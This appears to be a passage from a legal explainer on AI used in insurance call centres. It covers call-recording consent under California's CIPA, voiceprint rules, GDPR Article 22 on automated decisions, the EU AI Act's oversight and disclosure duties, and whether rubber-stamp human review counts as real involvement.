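Telling callers "This call will be recorded" may not be enough. Bleicher and Landis describe a lawsuit by a woman who heard a similar notice when she called a Chipotle. She says the notice didn't disclose that another company, SoundHound, was receiving the call and would use it to improve its AI. An insurer could say, "An outside company records and transcribes this call and may use it to improve its software." A caller who objects should have another way to get help.

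PPC Land's *California lawmakers pass SB 690 cutting CIPA tracking lawsuits* gives the damages as $5,000 per violation or three times the actual loss. If an insurer took 1,000 calls a day from California and each counted as one violation, it could in theory owe $5 million for a single day of calls.

Fenwick's *California Legislature Passes SB 690* explains that the version of the bill passed in 2026 limits only private lawsuits about a kind of tracking. An early version would have exempted recording for business purposes, as companies had hoped, but callers can still sue under sections 631 and 632. Companies have had more success in court with section 632.7, which covers calls on mobile and cordless phones. Loeb & Loeb's *Defeating the CIPA Call-Recording Wave* (2026) describes a June 2026 ruling for Papa John's that narrowed the section for corporate call centres.

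Software that identifies speakers can also fall under Illinois's biometric privacy law, which requires a company to get written consent before collecting a voiceprint (a record of what makes someone's voice recognisable) and to have a schedule for destroying it. Braswell (2026), in *AI-Powered Call Transcription Tools Present Class Action BIPA Risk*, reports that the judge in the Otter case let claims under this law continue because the software builds speaker profiles. Software that only labels voices "speaker A" and "speaker B" within one call may carry less risk, but an insurer should check whether it stores anything that could be used to recognise the customer on a later call.

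### Automated decisions under the GDPR

Once software acts without review, Article 22 of the GDPR may apply. It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal effects or affects them in a similarly significant way. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, authorised by law or based on her explicit consent. A company that relies on the contract or on consent must still let her give her side, contest the decision and have a human intervene. Decisions based on health data have stricter rules.

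If a customer asks to cancel a policy and the software cancels it, the software has carried out her decision, so Article 22 is unlikely to be a problem. Article 22 would be a problem if the software refused her claim because of something she said on the call.

The stranger who loses policy 4759 is a harder case. He didn't ask for anything, and losing insurance is clearly a legal effect, but the insurer could argue that it made a mistake rather than a decision about him. He may do better relying on other parts of the GDPR, which require accurate records and let people have errors corrected.

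Under exception review, Article 22 still applies to the calls that nobody reviews. If people check 2,000 of the insurer's 10,000 daily calls, the significant decisions on the other 8,000 are still solely automated.

### The EU AI Act

Article 14 of the AI Act requires human oversight only for AI systems that the law classes as high-risk. Ordinary transcription and call summaries aren't in that class. But the same software can become part of a high-risk system if a company uses it for a high-risk purpose, such as judging employees' performance.

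| Use | Usually high-risk, so Article 14 applies? | Must callers learn that they are dealing with AI under Article 50(1)? |
|---|---|---|
| Transcribing or summarising calls | No | No |
| Answering routine questions with a voicebot | No | Yes |
| Scoring employees on their calls | Yes | No |
| Assessing credit, or risk and prices for life or health insurance | Yes | Only if the AI talks to the caller |
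| Deciding how urgent an emergency call is | Yes | Only if the AI talks to the caller |

Article 14 requires the developer to design a high-risk system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, override its output and stop it. The company using the system has to assign oversight to people with the necessary training and authority. These rules were due to apply from August 2, 2026, but EU negotiators agreed in May 2026 to postpone them to December 2, 2027 for uses like those in the table, such as scoring an insurer's call-centre employees with AI.

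Since August 2, 2026, Article 50(1) of the EU AI Act has required developers to design voicebots to tell people, by the start of the conversation, that they are talking to AI, unless this is already obvious. It is probably less obvious when a synthetic voice hesitates and says "um".

Since February 2025, the Act has banned monitoring employees with software that infers emotions from their voices, except for medical or safety reasons. A call centre may still use such software on customers, but the Act lists this use as high-risk.

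### Telling Americans that they are talking to AI

No general federal rule in the United States requires companies to tell callers when AI answers. In 2024, the FCC ruled that AI voices count as "artificial" under the law on robocalls, so a company generally needs consent before it uses one to phone people. That year the FCC also proposed requiring such calls to disclose the use of AI. Neither the ruling nor the proposal covers calls that customers make to companies. A 2025 Senate bill, the Keep Call Centers in America Act, would require companies to disclose AI on customer-service calls and transfer callers to a person in the US if they ask.

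Utah requires many businesses to disclose that a customer is dealing with AI if the customer clearly asks. Maine requires disclosure when a chatbot, including a voice chatbot, could mislead a reasonable consumer into thinking it is human. California's 2019 law on undisclosed bots covers online communication, so it probably doesn't apply to ordinary phone calls. From January 2027, Californians will have a right to reach a human agent.

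The SEC order on Presto dealt with what the company told investors about its remote workers, not what it told customers. If an operator may listen to a voicebot's calls, the insurer should tell callers about the operator as well as the AI.

### Does a reviewer who approves everything count?

Under the GDPR, a signature from someone who never considers the decision probably doesn't count as human involvement. In guidance adopted in 2018, EU privacy regulators said companies can't avoid Article 22 by "fabricating human involvement". The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision and must consider all the relevant data. British law now similarly treats a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement".

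The Amsterdam Court of Appeal applied this idea to Uber in 2023. Uber had deactivated drivers' accounts after its software flagged possible fraud, and said that employees had reviewed the cases. A lower court had accepted this, but the appeal court did not, because Uber hadn't shown that the employees' involvement was much more than symbolic.

Later that year, the EU's highest court went further in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. It held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on the score to accept or reject someone. A vendor that calculates a fraud score from insurance calls could likewise be making an automated decision, even if an employee at the insurer formally rejects the claim.

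US law has no equivalent general duty, but a company can create one through its contracts. In 2023, ProPublica reported that doctors at the health insurer Cigna spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each of more than 300,000 claims that software had marked for denial. Patients sued, partly because their plans promised a decision by a medical director, and in 2025 a federal court let some of their claims continue.

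These rules don't require a reviewer to reject a certain share of drafts, since the software may usually be right. A regulator would have better reason to object if the reviewer had two seconds per draft, couldn't play the recording or needed a manager's permission to disagree. A reviewer who handles 400 drafts in seven hours has 63 seconds for each, which may be enough to check a policy number but not to decide whether a claim is fraudulent.

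Article 14 also requires that overseers of high-risk systems be able to stay aware of automation bias. Training alone is weak evidence that a company's reviewers resist it. If the insurer plants 20 wrong decisions among a reviewer's drafts and she catches 17, it has good evidence that she is checking them. If she approves 19, the insurer has to change how she works, or accept that the software is making the decisions and give customers the rights that apply in that case.
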